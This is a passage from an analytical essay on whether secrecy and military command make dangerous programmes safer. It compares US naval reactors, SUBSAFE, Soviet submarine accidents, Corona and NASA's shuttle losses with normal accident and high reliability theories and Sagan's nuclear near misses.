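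The military's case for waiting was also reasonable. Accidents had become rare, the Air Force said it had improved its firefighting, and replacements for the old weapons were always expected within a few years. Adding safety devices also carried risks, since a faulty one had made many W47 warheads unreliable. Retiring the old weapons eventually solved most of the problem, as the services had predicted.

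But the replacements took much longer than anyone had implied in 1974, and the services kept weapons on alert that they knew did not meet their own government's standard. The people who understood the danger could not overrule the decision-makers, who had other things to buy. Sagan attributes delays of this kind to the interests of the organisations involved. Secrecy made the imbalance worse by confining the dispute to people who worked for one side or the other. Peurifoy obeyed the secrecy rules, spent sixteen years briefing insiders, and later said he regretted not having been braver. Cheney acted within weeks of the first newspaper articles. The press and Congress cannot have all the credit, because the Cold War was ending, which made it much easier to take missiles off alert. Glenn and Watkins had also been pressing the case before the public heard of it.

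The usual reply to such criticism is that no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident. In 1990 Kidder called the nuclear safety record of American weapons "perfect". Outsiders can trust this claim more than most official claims about secret programmes, because a nuclear explosion is almost impossible to hide. The record also covers decades of crashes, fires and handling mistakes, many of them involving weapons that did not meet the 1968 standards.

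Smaller accidents are easier to keep quiet. In 1992 Britain's Ministry of Defence acknowledged about twenty accidents and incidents with nuclear weapons since 1960, after a safety review by Sir Ronald Oxburgh. The ministry published a list of 27 only in 2003, after a six-year campaign by *The Guardian*. Peter Burt, in a 2017 report for the Nuclear Information Service, a British campaign group, collected 110 accidents, near misses and other dangerous incidents across the whole British programme. His count includes factory accidents, security breaches and submarine collisions, so it is not comparable with the ministry's. Some of the cases could have been much worse, such as a 1987 accident in which a lorry carrying two nuclear weapons overturned on an icy road in Wiltshire.

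## Secret programmes with good records, 1955 to the present

In January 1955 the submarine *Nautilus* was the first ship to go to sea on nuclear power. The US Navy has since run reactors in submarines, cruisers and aircraft carriers, with most of the technical requirements classified and every operator at sea under military orders. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) counts more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation to the end of 2024 (a reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year). It has never reported a reactor accident. No other programme supports as strongly the claim that secrecy and command together prevent safety failures.

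### One admiral and a flat organisation

Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineer, started the programme in 1948 and ran it until 1982. Its headquarters, Naval Reactors, belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. When Rickover retired, President Ronald Reagan signed an order preserving the director's powers, and Congress later put them into law. The director is a four-star admiral with a technical background who serves for eight years, the longest fixed term in the American military. Houston (2024), the present director, told the Senate he was in his first year, so he should still be in charge in 2031, when reactors he approves now go to sea.

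With warheads, the laboratories designed weapons that the services then owned, and each side could leave a defect to the other. The director of Naval Reactors cannot do this, because he is responsible for the reactors from the first research to the disposal of the scrap. Neither can his engineers. Bowman, who was then director, told Congress in his 2003 *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* that a junior engineer who works on a component often answers for the same system years later.

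Rickover interviewed every officer who applied to join, and his successors still do. Recruits spend 24 weeks in the classroom and another 24 learning to run a working reactor. Rickover wanted operators to know why a rule existed as well as what it required. The operators at Chernobyl knew the rule on control rods but not the reason for it.

The director also has several ways to find out what is happening on a ship without relying on the captain's superiors. NASA (2003) described them after studying the programme. Captains write to the director every quarter, or every month during major maintenance. The heads of his field offices at shipyards and laboratories write every two weeks. Once a year an examining board spends two or three days aboard each ship, gives the engineering crew a written test and watches them handle simulated emergencies. The board reports to the ship's superiors and to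 Naval Reactors at the same time, so neither the captain nor the fleet can withhold a bad result from the director. In the shipyards, the director's staff make unannounced checks on every shift and can stop unsafe work.

In the invented case of Ruth Akers, a warning that had to pass four managers reached the top about 41 per cent of the time. At Naval Reactors, there are usually only two managers between an engineer and the director. If each again passes on four warnings in five, 64 per cent reach the director, and a second, independent route of the same quality would raise that to about 87 per cent.

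Crews must report even small faults, such as blown fuses and mistakes made in training, and other ships receive the reports. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers in the 1980s also attributed much of their safe operation to such habits. Naval plants sound an alarm only when an operator needs to respond. At Three Mile Island, more than 50 alarms were active before the accident, and about 100 more went off when it began.

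The director's main contractors earn a fixed fee, with no bonus for finishing early. Bowman said that when his staff disagreed, he heard both sides before deciding, and that nobody feared reprisal. Most of the evidence about how freely people dissent comes from the programme's own leaders, and a Naval Reactors manager helped check NASA's description for accuracy. So much power in one office can also be abused. In 1985 the Secretary of the Navy censured Rickover, by then retired, for accepting gifts worth more than $67,000 from a submarine builder.

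### Who has checked the record

The programme compiles most of the figures about itself. Three of its staff wrote its latest safety report, *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026), and its director approved it. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) reports that the programme's ships have steamed more than 179 million miles, a total that only the Navy can calculate.

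Outsiders have had some access to the naval reactor programme. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil power stations, reviews each new class of naval reactor, but the Navy doesn't need a licence from it. In 1980 two former instructors at a training reactor in Windsor, Connecticut, made 17 allegations about leaking valves, asbestos dust and other hazards, and the congressional audit office examined them (GAO, 1980).

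GAO published a fuller review in 1991, after a House subcommittee chairman became concerned about new allegations and what GAO called the programme's "historically limited external oversight". According to NASA, the auditors had unrestricted access for 14 months and read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 incident reports from the Navy's land-based reactors. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1991) found no evidence that radiological operations were unsafe or that anyone had exceeded the annual radiation limit. The auditors looked at laboratories and reactors on land, so their findings are weaker evidence about submarines at sea.

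A serious accident at sea would still be hard to hide for seventy years. More than 158,000 people have qualified as operators, they leave the Navy and talk, and the ships visit more than 50 foreign countries and territories. Smaller events could more easily go unreported. The Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* claims only that no American vessel has had a reactor accident or radioactive release "that has harmed human health or the environment". In 2008 the Navy disclosed that the submarine *Houston* had been leaking very slightly radioactive water for about two years, including during visits to Japan.

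The controls have also failed at times. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped chemical checks on the reactor's cooling water and falsified the log. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors from the programme over cheating in qualification exams at a training site. Neither case led to an accident, but the cheating had gone on for at least seven years, undetected through many inspections.

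A record of no accidents in 7,600 reactor-years makes it unlikely that the true rate is worse than about one in 2,500 reactor-years, since at that rate the chance of seeing none would be about 5 per cent. The record does not prove that the Navy is safer than civilian industry. American civil water-cooled power stations have had one meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in about 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate the Navy would have expected about 1.5 accidents, with roughly a one-in-five chance of none. Naval reactors are smaller than civil ones, which helps safety, but they also have to survive battle and change power often.

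### The loss of *Thresher*

On 10 April 1963 the submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. She was the first of a new class and the Navy's most advanced submarine. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) presents the Navy's reconstruction of the loss. Sullivan, then responsible for the Navy's submarine safety standards, acknowledged to Congress that nobody knows the exact cause.

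*Thresher* had about 3,000 pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure, held together with silver brazing, a kind of high-temperature soldering. At her last overhaul, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, on condition that testing did not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent were substandard, but the submarine still went to sea. If the sample was typical, more than 400 of the joints were substandard. Allowing for sampling error, the number was probably at least 250.

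The Navy thinks at least one joint burst and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor, and the submarine lost the power to drive itself upwards. The crew then tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air. Air cools as it expands, and moisture in it probably froze and blocked the pipes. A witness told the court of inquiry, in testimony the Navy kept secret for decades, that the air system contained only the standard screens supplied with its valves. Tests on a sister submarine showed that ice could clog such screens within seconds.

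Naval Reactors has never counted the loss of *Thresher* as a reactor accident, and there is no sign that her reactor caused the flooding. But Naval Reactors' procedures at the time required operators to restart the reactor slowly after a shutdown and to close off the remaining steam. Those rules protected the reactor, and may have taken away the crew's last chance of reaching the surface. Naval Reactors later introduced a faster restart.

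The shipyard had the test results, so secrecy did not hide the bad joints from the people who could have fixed them. As with the W47 and the SRAM-A, officials knew of a defect but put the schedule or the mission first.

### Evidence for every part

Within two months of the sinking, the Navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE. Its only purpose is to keep water out of the submarine and to make sure it can surface if water gets in. Other offices deal with fires, weapons and the reactor. Engineers mark the programme's boundary on drawings of each submarine, so workers can tell whether a pipe or valve falls inside it.

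When a shipyard replaces a valve on a seawater pipe, someone has to authorise opening the system and list the work. The yard must show that the valve is made of the right metal, the fitter signs for the installation, and an inspector signs for the pressure test. The Navy keeps these records, which it calls objective quality evidence, for the life of the submarine. Sullivan told Congress that if a record is missing, there is no basis for certifying the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

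Three parties must agree before a submarine is certified. A technical authority is responsible for the standards and decides on any exceptions. The programme manager, who is responsible for cost and delivery, has to meet those standards. A separate safety office audits both the finished submarine and the organisations that work on it, including the Navy's own headquarters. Representatives of the technical authority and the safety office must attend when the manager presents the evidence for certification, and any of the three can stop the process until the problem is resolved, a power that *Thresher*'s inspectors did not have. Everyone in the programme also has yearly training, which includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

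The system has weakened at least once. In the mid-1980s the Navy audited itself and found complacency "fostered by past success", with staff treating requirements as goals. The loss record had not revealed this, because no certified submarine had sunk. The destruction of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 made the auditing more urgent.

Records are also reliable only if the people who write them are honest. Between 1985 and 2017 the director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. A colleague noticed altered test cards, and a court sent the director to prison in 2022. No hull failed, but Navy auditors had missed the fraud for decades.

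### What the losses show

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. In the 63 years since, it has lost one, the *Scorpion*, which sank in the Atlantic in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. At the old rate it would have lost about 21, so luck cannot explain the decline.

Much of the fall came before SUBSAFE, however. Many of the 16 were primitive boats that sank before 1945. From 1946 until SUBSAFE began, the Navy lost three submarines, one to a battery explosion and fire, one to a collision, and *Thresher*. That rate would have produced about 11 losses since 1963, still far more than one. But only *Thresher* sank in the way SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. With only one such loss, the expected number for that period could plausibly have been anything from 0.03 to 5.6. The loss figures therefore show that American submarines became much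 safer, but not how much of the improvement came from SUBSAFE.

The Navy excludes *Scorpion* from SUBSAFE's record because she had no SUBSAFE certificate. It had postponed much of her safety work to get her back to sea sooner, and had restricted how deep she could dive. Sullivan also said that SUBSAFE would not have prevented her loss. The first argument is sound, since the programme wasn't responsible for a submarine it never certified. The second is weaker, because experts still disagree about whether a torpedo, a battery or something else sank her. Her loss does count in any judgement of the Navy's command as a whole, because the Navy chose to send her to sea.

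A better sign that SUBSAFE works came in January 2005, when the submarine *San Francisco* struck an undersea mountain south of Guam at high speed. One sailor died and many others were hurt, but the pressure hull held, and the crew blew the ballast tanks and surfaced.

### The Soviet fleet

The Soviet Union built about 250 nuclear submarines, also in secret and under military command, and their reactors caused at least three fatal accidents. In July 1961 a cooling pipe leaked on the submarine K-19 in the North Atlantic. The reactor had no built-in emergency cooling, so crewmen welded together a makeshift system in intense radiation. It worked, but eight of them died within weeks. In May 1968 impurities blocked the flow of the molten lead and bismuth that cooled K-27's reactor, and nine men died. In August 1985, at a naval yard near Vladivostok, workers refuelling K-431 lifted the reactor's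 lid too far and pulled out the control rods with it. The reactor exploded, killing ten people.

If the two navies had run equal risks for equal periods, the chance that all three accidents would be Soviet would have been one in eight. Published lists include several other serious Soviet reactor accidents, among them uncontrolled start-ups in shipyards in 1965 and 1970. The chance that all of six accidents would be Soviet is one in 64, so the difference in reactor safety is very probably real.

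The gap in sunken submarines is smaller. By 1991 three Soviet nuclear submarines had sunk on operations and never returned to service, compared with two American ones from a smaller fleet. The American advantage dates from after 1968. The Soviet sinkings came in 1970, 1986 and 1989. Russia lost a fourth submarine, the *Kursk*, in 2000, when a torpedo exploded and all 118 men aboard died.

Secrecy and hierarchy cannot explain the difference between the two fleets, because both had them. Money and haste explain part of it. The Soviet navy was trying to catch up, and former officers have described shipyards handing over boats with known defects to meet the annual plan. The Americans were more willing to give up performance. Their second nuclear submarine, *Seawolf*, also had a liquid-metal reactor. The reactor ran successfully until its first refuelling, but Rickover replaced it with a water-cooled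 one. The Soviet navy kept ordering liquid-metal submarines after the K-27 accident, partly because they were very fast.

Authority was also more divided in the Soviet Union, where one ministry built the submarines, another controlled much of the reactor work, and the navy had to operate what they delivered. No single engineer had Rickover's power to reject a component, a shipyard's work and an unfit crew. Naval Reactors sends reports of mishaps around its whole programme and teaches its staff about other people's accidents, whereas the Soviet navy kept its accidents secret even from some of the country's own reactor specialists.

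The two countries differed in too many other ways for a close comparison. A closer one is with the US Army, which ran its own small reactors in the same years, also under military discipline and with the Atomic Energy Commission as partner. On 3 January 1961 one of these reactors, the SL-1 in Idaho, exploded and killed its three operators after one of them pulled the central control rod too far out by hand. The design let a single rod start a runaway reaction, and the rods had been sticking for weeks. American military command was therefore not enough to make a reactor safe. Naval Reactors now uses the SL-1 accident in its training.

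### Twelve failures and a roll of film

Corona, the first American reconnaissance satellite to return pictures from orbit, is often cited as proof that secret teams can do difficult things quickly. The CIA and the Air Force ran it jointly from 1958, with a small staff under Richard Bissell of the CIA. The satellite photographed the Soviet Union and dropped the film by parachute in a capsule, which an aircraft was supposed to catch over the Pacific.

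About a dozen missions failed, beginning with the first attempt in early 1959. Some rockets never reached orbit. The film became brittle in a vacuum and snapped. One capsule's rocket fired in the wrong direction and sent it into a higher orbit. Another capsule came down near Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, and the Americans never found it. The engineers changed the film base and replaced the small rockets that spun the capsule with jets of cold gas. For the flight of August 1960, they replaced the camera with instruments to measure any faults. Nothing went wrong, and the Navy recovered the capsule from the sea. A week later, the next capsule returned with film that covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined.

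The Corona team learned fast mainly because it could fail often without risking a crew. It launched 13 rockets in under 18 months, and each flight sent back data. Newport, by contrast, had tested its secret torpedo exploder against a real hull only twice. Corona's team was also small enough that the people who analysed a failure could change the next satellite, and its sponsors in the White House did not cancel the programme.

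Secrecy may have helped to protect that patience. But the government announced the launches as scientific flights under the cover name Discoverer, so newspapers reported many of the failures without knowing the flights' real purpose. The Air Force's other reconnaissance satellite project, Samos, was also secret and returned very little of use, which suggests that secrecy was not the main reason for success.

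Corona's failures were quality failures, so they are weak evidence about whether secret programmes are safe. Learning by trial and error also depends on failures being harmless. Corona's nearly always were, though in 1964 a capsule came down in Venezuela, where farmers found it. A navy cannot use trial and error to learn how to keep submarines from sinking, nor can a weapons laboratory use it to find out which bombs explode in a fire.

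### What NASA lacked

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up during re-entry, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers decided they did not need any. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared NASA with Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE to find out why NASA had lost two shuttles while the other two programmes had good safety records.

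NASA is a useful comparison because it was mostly open but also hierarchical. It published its accident reports and flew its shuttles in front of television cameras. A historical essay in NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) quotes the sociologist Diane Vaughan on the agency's "production pressures" and "allegiance to hierarchy". The board found that managers spent at least as much time on whether the engineers had followed the proper channels as on why they wanted the pictures.

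NASA also had safety offices, but they drew much of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check, and the shuttle's managers controlled both the engineering and the safety work. In the Navy, the people who controlled the technical requirements did not answer to the managers who had to deliver on time. The board concluded that this independence mattered most. It found similar independence at the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that verifies Air Force rockets before launch. The Air Force's expendable rockets failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial ones, but the rockets were different, so checking may not explain the whole gap.

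| Programme | Secret | Strict command | Engineers who could block managers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US submarine hulls to 1963 | Yes | Yes | No | *Thresher* lost |
| US submarine hulls under SUBSAFE | Yes | Yes | Yes | No certified submarine lost |
| US naval reactors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No reactor accident reported |
| Soviet naval reactors | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | At least three fatal accidents |
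| Space shuttle to 2003 | Mostly no | Yes | No | Two crews lost in 113 flights |

The good results correlate with technical independence, not with secrecy or command. The table cannot prove this, because it has only five rows and whoever compiles such a table already knows the results. Naval Reactors also fits the pattern less well than SUBSAFE, because its director controls both the budget and the safety of his reactors. He is independent of the fleet and of the officers who buy ships, but nobody inside his own organisation can overrule him. Command still helped in both Navy programmes, because a safety engineer's veto has little effect unless shipyards have to obey it.

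Secrecy made it harder for NASA engineers to assess damage to the shuttle *Atlantis* in December 1988. The shuttle was carrying a classified military satellite when debris struck it during launch and damaged more than 700 places on its heat shield. The commander, Robert Gibson, saw the damage through a camera on the shuttle's arm and thought the crew might die. Because the mission was secret, he had to send the pictures over an encrypted link, which slowed their transmission and blurred them, and engineers in Houston told him the damage was minor. *Atlantis* landed safely with one tile missing.

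Naval Reactors has relied on public information about accidents elsewhere. From 1996 to 2003 it put more than 5,000 of its staff through a seminar on the *Challenger* accident, based partly on Vaughan's published research, and it also teaches staff about Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Few outsiders can study Naval Reactors' own mishaps in the same way.

Naval Reactors has also run one reactor openly. In 1957 Rickover's engineers opened a civil power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and published much of the technology so that private companies could copy it. Naval Reactors insisted on training and procedure there as strictly as it did for submarines, and the station operated until 1982 without a serious accident, a record as clean as the naval programme's. One reactor over 25 years is a small sample, but it is the nearest thing to a test of Naval Reactors without the secrecy.

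## Theories of organisational safety and their test in the archives, 1984 to 2012

The power station at Three Mile Island had licensed operators and several layers of safeguards, yet part of its reactor core melted in March 1979. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, studied the accident for the presidential commission. He wrote that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019). He then compared it with accidents in chemical plants, ships, aircraft and dams, and argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems will sometimes fail badly however well people run them.

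Three years later, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, described organisations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong, including the crews of American aircraft carriers. His argument became known as normal accident theory and theirs as high reliability theory. Both theories predict less benefit from military discipline than defenders of the command claim do.

### Complexity and coupling

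Perrow's theory depends on two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Other instruments suggested that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency water supply. None of these faults was serious alone, but together they left the reactor core uncovered.

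The second property is tight coupling, meaning there is no slack between the parts, so a failure in one immediately affects the next. Borrie's *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, explains that a complex system is not necessarily prone to catastrophe if it is loosely coupled, because people have time to work out what has gone wrong. Perrow classed universities as complex but loosely coupled, and dams as tightly coupled but fairly simple. He thought nuclear power stations and nuclear weapons had both properties, and he wanted society to give them up. By "normal" he meant that the possibility of such an accident is built into the design, not that it happens often.

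On this theory, a strict chain of command solves at most half the problem. A tightly coupled system needs central control because there is no time for debate, while a complex one needs people on the spot who can depart from the rules when something unforeseen happens. An organisation cannot fully do both at once. This conflict arose at Damascus, when a distant headquarters overruled the local commander over the silo hatch.

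However, the theory is hard to refute, because Perrow gave no scale for measuring complexity or coupling and no accident rate. If an organisation has had a clean record for seventy years, as Naval Reactors has, his supporters can always reply that not enough time has passed for an accident to happen.

### Landing aircraft on a ship

The Berkeley researchers spent long periods aboard the carriers *Carl Vinson* and *Enterprise*, under four captains. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes working conditions that ought to have caused constant accidents. Aircraft took off and landed on one short, moving deck, among fuel and live bombs. Many of the crew were about 20 years old, and almost everyone aboard left within 40 months.

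The researchers found that a carrier's organisation was much flatter during flight operations than its steep formal hierarchy. They had expected to see people following formal orders. The lowest-ranking sailor on the deck could stop all flying without asking anyone, and had a duty to do so if he saw a danger. His superiors might review his decision later, but they did not punish him for being wrong. Officers from different units settled the next day's flying by arguing about it, and appealed to a senior officer only on the rare occasions they could not agree.

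The researchers could quantify errors in one task, setting the machinery below deck that brakes a landing aircraft after it catches a cable. Crews must set four separate engines for each aircraft's weight and speed, while up to a dozen people listen for mistakes. By April 1987 aircraft had landed on *Enterprise* 250,000 times, which required about a million settings, and no recorded error had led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced personnel thought there had been six or seven serious errors in the whole fleet over twenty years. From this the researchers estimated an error rate of about one in a million.

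That estimate covers a single task. Flight-deck fires killed 134 men on *Forrestal* in 1967 and 28 on *Enterprise* in 1969. *Enterprise* also struck a rock off San Diego not long before the study appeared, possibly because it had taken on an unusually difficult exercise. The Navy decided where the researchers could go, but they still reported things it may not have liked. They found that the risks to one ship's crew were visibly higher when the Navy shortened its training by two weeks to save money, and that the Navy was reluctant to admit that a ship was not ready.

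This research supports one version of the claim that hierarchical control prevents safety failures. Rochlin and his colleagues thought rank was useful because everyone knew where they stood, which made it easier to cooperate and share information. But the safety came from allowing junior people to interrupt their superiors, and at Baikonur nobody could interrupt Marshal Nedelin. The researchers expected the Soviet navy, which was more rigid and trained its sailors less at sea, to lose lives in learning to operate large carriers. They did not test secrecy, and the thousands of people living on a carrier could hardly conceal a crash from one another.

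In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan set out the two theories side by side in a table, which Borrie reproduces. Four of the differences matter most for secret military programmes:

| Question | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Do extra safeguards help? | Yes, because backups can make up for unreliable parts | Often not, because they add complexity and encourage risk-taking |
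| Who should make decisions? | People on the spot | The system needs both local and central control, which conflict |
| Does a strong, disciplined culture help? | Yes, because people respond in consistent ways | The military model conflicts with democratic values |
| Do organisations learn from accidents? | Yes, by trial and error and by simulation | Poorly, because people deny responsibility and misreport events |

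### A bear, a tape and an unguarded silo

Sagan's table comes from his own test of the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which used formerly classified archives to look for near misses in the American nuclear forces. He chose a case that should have favoured high reliability theory. Preventing an accidental nuclear war had a very high priority, money was plentiful, and the people in charge of the weapons were disciplined, highly trained and isolated from civilian life.

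Several of his near misses happened in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and put its forces on alert. Phillips retells them in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, relying on Sagan wherever accounts differ. Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the area. At Volk Field, in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the alert, so they thought war had begun. They were starting down the runway when a car from the command centre raced out and signalled them to stop.

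This was the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind. The alarm was meant to protect the base against sabotage, and the ban on drills was a sensible precaution, but together they removed the pilots' main reason to doubt a false order. Because these fighters carried weapons for shooting down bombers, the most likely disaster was a nuclear explosion in the air over North America, not the start of a nuclear war.

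On the morning of 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. The operators reported that an attack was under way and predicted an impact near Tampa, Florida, at 9.02. Other radars that could have checked the report were not operating, and the office that normally told Moorestown about satellites had taken on other work for the crisis. The alarm ended when no explosion occurred at the predicted time.

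The crisis also weakened control over the weapons. At Malmstrom Air Force Base, in Montana, crews rushed to prepare the first Minuteman missiles. They normally stored the launch equipment and codes separately, but had no guards to escort them, so they put everything in the silo. For a time one person could have launched an armed missile. At Vandenberg, in California, the Air Force was fitting nuclear warheads to its missiles but had kept one unarmed Atlas for a test planned before the crisis. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan's account of how the base launched it at 4 a.m. on 26 October. Leaders in Washington did not know about the launch, though they were closely following the state of the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

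People caught both false alarms within minutes, which a high reliability theorist could count as a success. Sagan gave more of the credit to individual good sense and luck. The archives cannot settle this disagreement because they show how each incident ended, but not how often similar incidents would end differently. They do show that the chain of command had less control than its leaders believed.

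### Safeguards that fail together

Sagan disagreed most directly with the Berkeley group about backups. In a conference paper summarising his case, *Limits of safety* (1995), he argued that extra safety devices in a complex organisation often produce hidden common-mode failures, in which a single cause defeats several devices at once.

As with the strong links in a warhead, two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together only once in a million if their failures are independent. But if 5 per cent of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats both, shared failures happen 50 times in a million demands (0.05 × 0.001), and independent failures add roughly one more. The pair then fails about once in 20,000 demands, about 50 times as often as if all failures were independent. Adding a third safeguard makes almost no difference if the shared cause would defeat it too.

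On 24 November 1961, a failure of this kind cut off Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, from the air defence headquarters and the early-warning radars. The lines were supposed to follow independent routes, including commercial telephone circuits. An enemy attack therefore seemed more likely than a coincidence, and bomber crews across the country started their engines. In fact, all the routes ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The command radioed a bomber near the Greenland radar as an independent check and established that there was no attack.

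Compartmentalisation could easily conceal a shared part like the relay station, although there is no evidence that secrecy concealed that one. If two teams each build a safeguard and are not allowed to describe it to each other, only someone with access to both safeguards can see that they depend on the same part.

Careful organisations can reduce the problem. On the carriers, the four braking engines are in different compartments, and a separate team sets each one by hand. Rochlin and his colleagues concluded that all four could be set wrongly together only if the control tower gave the wrong setting, so the Navy added checks there. This is good evidence against the view that backups usually make things worse. But crews brake aircraft hundreds of times a day, so they have many chances to discover what goes wrong, whereas nobody had practised running the nuclear forces through a real crisis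 before 1962.

### Learning in isolation

High reliability theorists regarded a strong shared culture as a source of safety. Sagan accepted that it could be, but argued that isolation and intense loyalty also give people reasons to protect their unit. They may keep mistakes quiet, distrust outside experts or remember events in a way that clears their colleagues. Secrecy makes this easier because outsiders cannot check. In his 1995 summary, he attributes the problem to the "parochial interests" of an organisation's members.

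Incidents involving test tapes give some support to his argument. After the false alarm at Moorestown, the United States kept testing its warning system on equipment in operational use. On 9 November 1979 an exercise tape caused screens at four command centres to show a full-scale Soviet attack. The Air Force launched several aircraft, including the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Officers checked the radars and satellites and ended the alarm after six minutes.

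Outsiders knew about the 1979 alarm, unlike the one in 1962. Senator Charles Percy happened to be at the air defence headquarters and reportedly described absolute panic. The General Accounting Office investigated, and the Air Force built a separate site for running test tapes. Publicity may have produced this remedy, but the 1979 alarm was also much larger than the one in 1962 and might have led to the same change even if it had stayed secret. The command could learn from a secret incident when the lesson was simple. After a missile test from Florida worried the Moorestown operators during the Cuban crisis, the command ordered that radar sites receive advance notice of test launches.

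A faulty computer chip caused more false alarms in June 1980. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable, but that "human safeguards" would keep them under control. His expectation of false warnings is close to Perrow's view, and his confidence in human safeguards is close to the Berkeley group's.

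Sharing reports helps sites learn about problems sooner. Suppose ten sites use the same equipment, and each meets a particular warning sign at random, once every 20 years on average. Together they meet the sign ten times as often as one site does, so if they share reports, they all learn of it after two years on average instead of 20. Within five years, a site that shares reports has a 92 per cent chance of learning about the problem, compared with 22 per cent for a site on its own.

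A secret programme can have this whole benefit if it lets staff at different sites share information. Naval Reactors circulates its incident reports among its sites, while Chernobyl's staff never learned the real causes of the accident at Leningrad. So in this example the damage comes from compartmentalisation between sites, not from secrecy towards the public. The benefit also depends on people reporting what they see. If they keep quiet about half the warnings for fear of blame, the average wait doubles to four years.

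Sagan uncovered several near misses that outsiders had not known about for thirty years, so other organisations could not have learned from them. But insiders had recorded many of these in official files, where he found them. There is bound to be less evidence that loyalty and secrecy kept other incidents from being recorded at all, because historians cannot find those incidents in the files.

### The Berkeley reply and Sagan's concession

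In 1994 Todd La Porte replied that Sagan had turned the Berkeley group's work into a straw man. He said the researchers had tried to describe how a few organisations managed dangerous work so well. They had not claimed that good management could prevent every accident, or that all organisations could copy what they had seen. Their 1987 article supports him on this point, since they begin by accepting that Perrow's view is well grounded in experience and theory. Roberts also recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the group's interest began with a growing number of catastrophes.

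The reply is fair, but it makes high reliability research less useful to defenders of secret programmes. If the research only describes how some successful organisations work, it does not show that a new programme with similar rules will be safe. Researchers who study only successful organisations also cannot tell how many others did the same things and failed.

In a passage that Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan, too, concedes that the American nuclear forces did worse than people knew but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. He did not think the organisations were incompetent. Politicians had set them the always/never problem, which he thought no organisation could fully solve. He still wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who expected nuclear weapons to remain safe indefinitely.

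The long delay in repairing older warheads fits Sagan's view that safety competes with other goals. SUBSAFE suggests that an organisation can still protect one safety goal if it gives someone the power to insist on it. Neither theory predicts when an organisation will do this. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson takes a position between the two. *High reliability organizations* points out that she addresses the same features of complex systems as Perrow but is less pessimistic about them.

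### Two kinds of secrecy on one shuttle flight

Information can also go missing when nobody is trying to hide it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Naval Reactors used in its training, studied how NASA came to launch the shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that most of the managers had followed the rules, although many people believed they had knowingly risked the crew's lives.

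Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had let hot gas through on earlier flights. Each time, engineers examined the damage and found reasons to accept it. The evidence was spread across many flights and offices, and each level of management passed a shorter account of it to the next. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather. Their own managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument.

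Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's own divisions can keep its members from seeing risks, even when nobody intends to conceal them. Specialists know different things, summaries leave out doubts, and safety staff depend on the people they oversee for information. This happened at NASA, which was mostly open, so declassifying a programme would not remove the problem. Classification probably makes it worse, because compartmentalisation can make it a crime for a worried engineer to telephone a friend in another department.

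Both kinds of secrecy affected STS-27, the classified flight of December 1988 on which the shuttle *Atlantis* was damaged. It was the second shuttle flight after the loss of *Challenger*, and NASA's *STS-27* page still lists its launch weight and orbital altitude as classified. AmericaSpace's *‘Dying All Tensed-Up’* (2018) quotes Mike Mullane, one of the astronauts, who saw that at least one tile was missing and hundreds more seemed damaged. The damage extended towards the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, and a hole in one of *Columbia*'s equivalent panels destroyed that shuttle in 2003.

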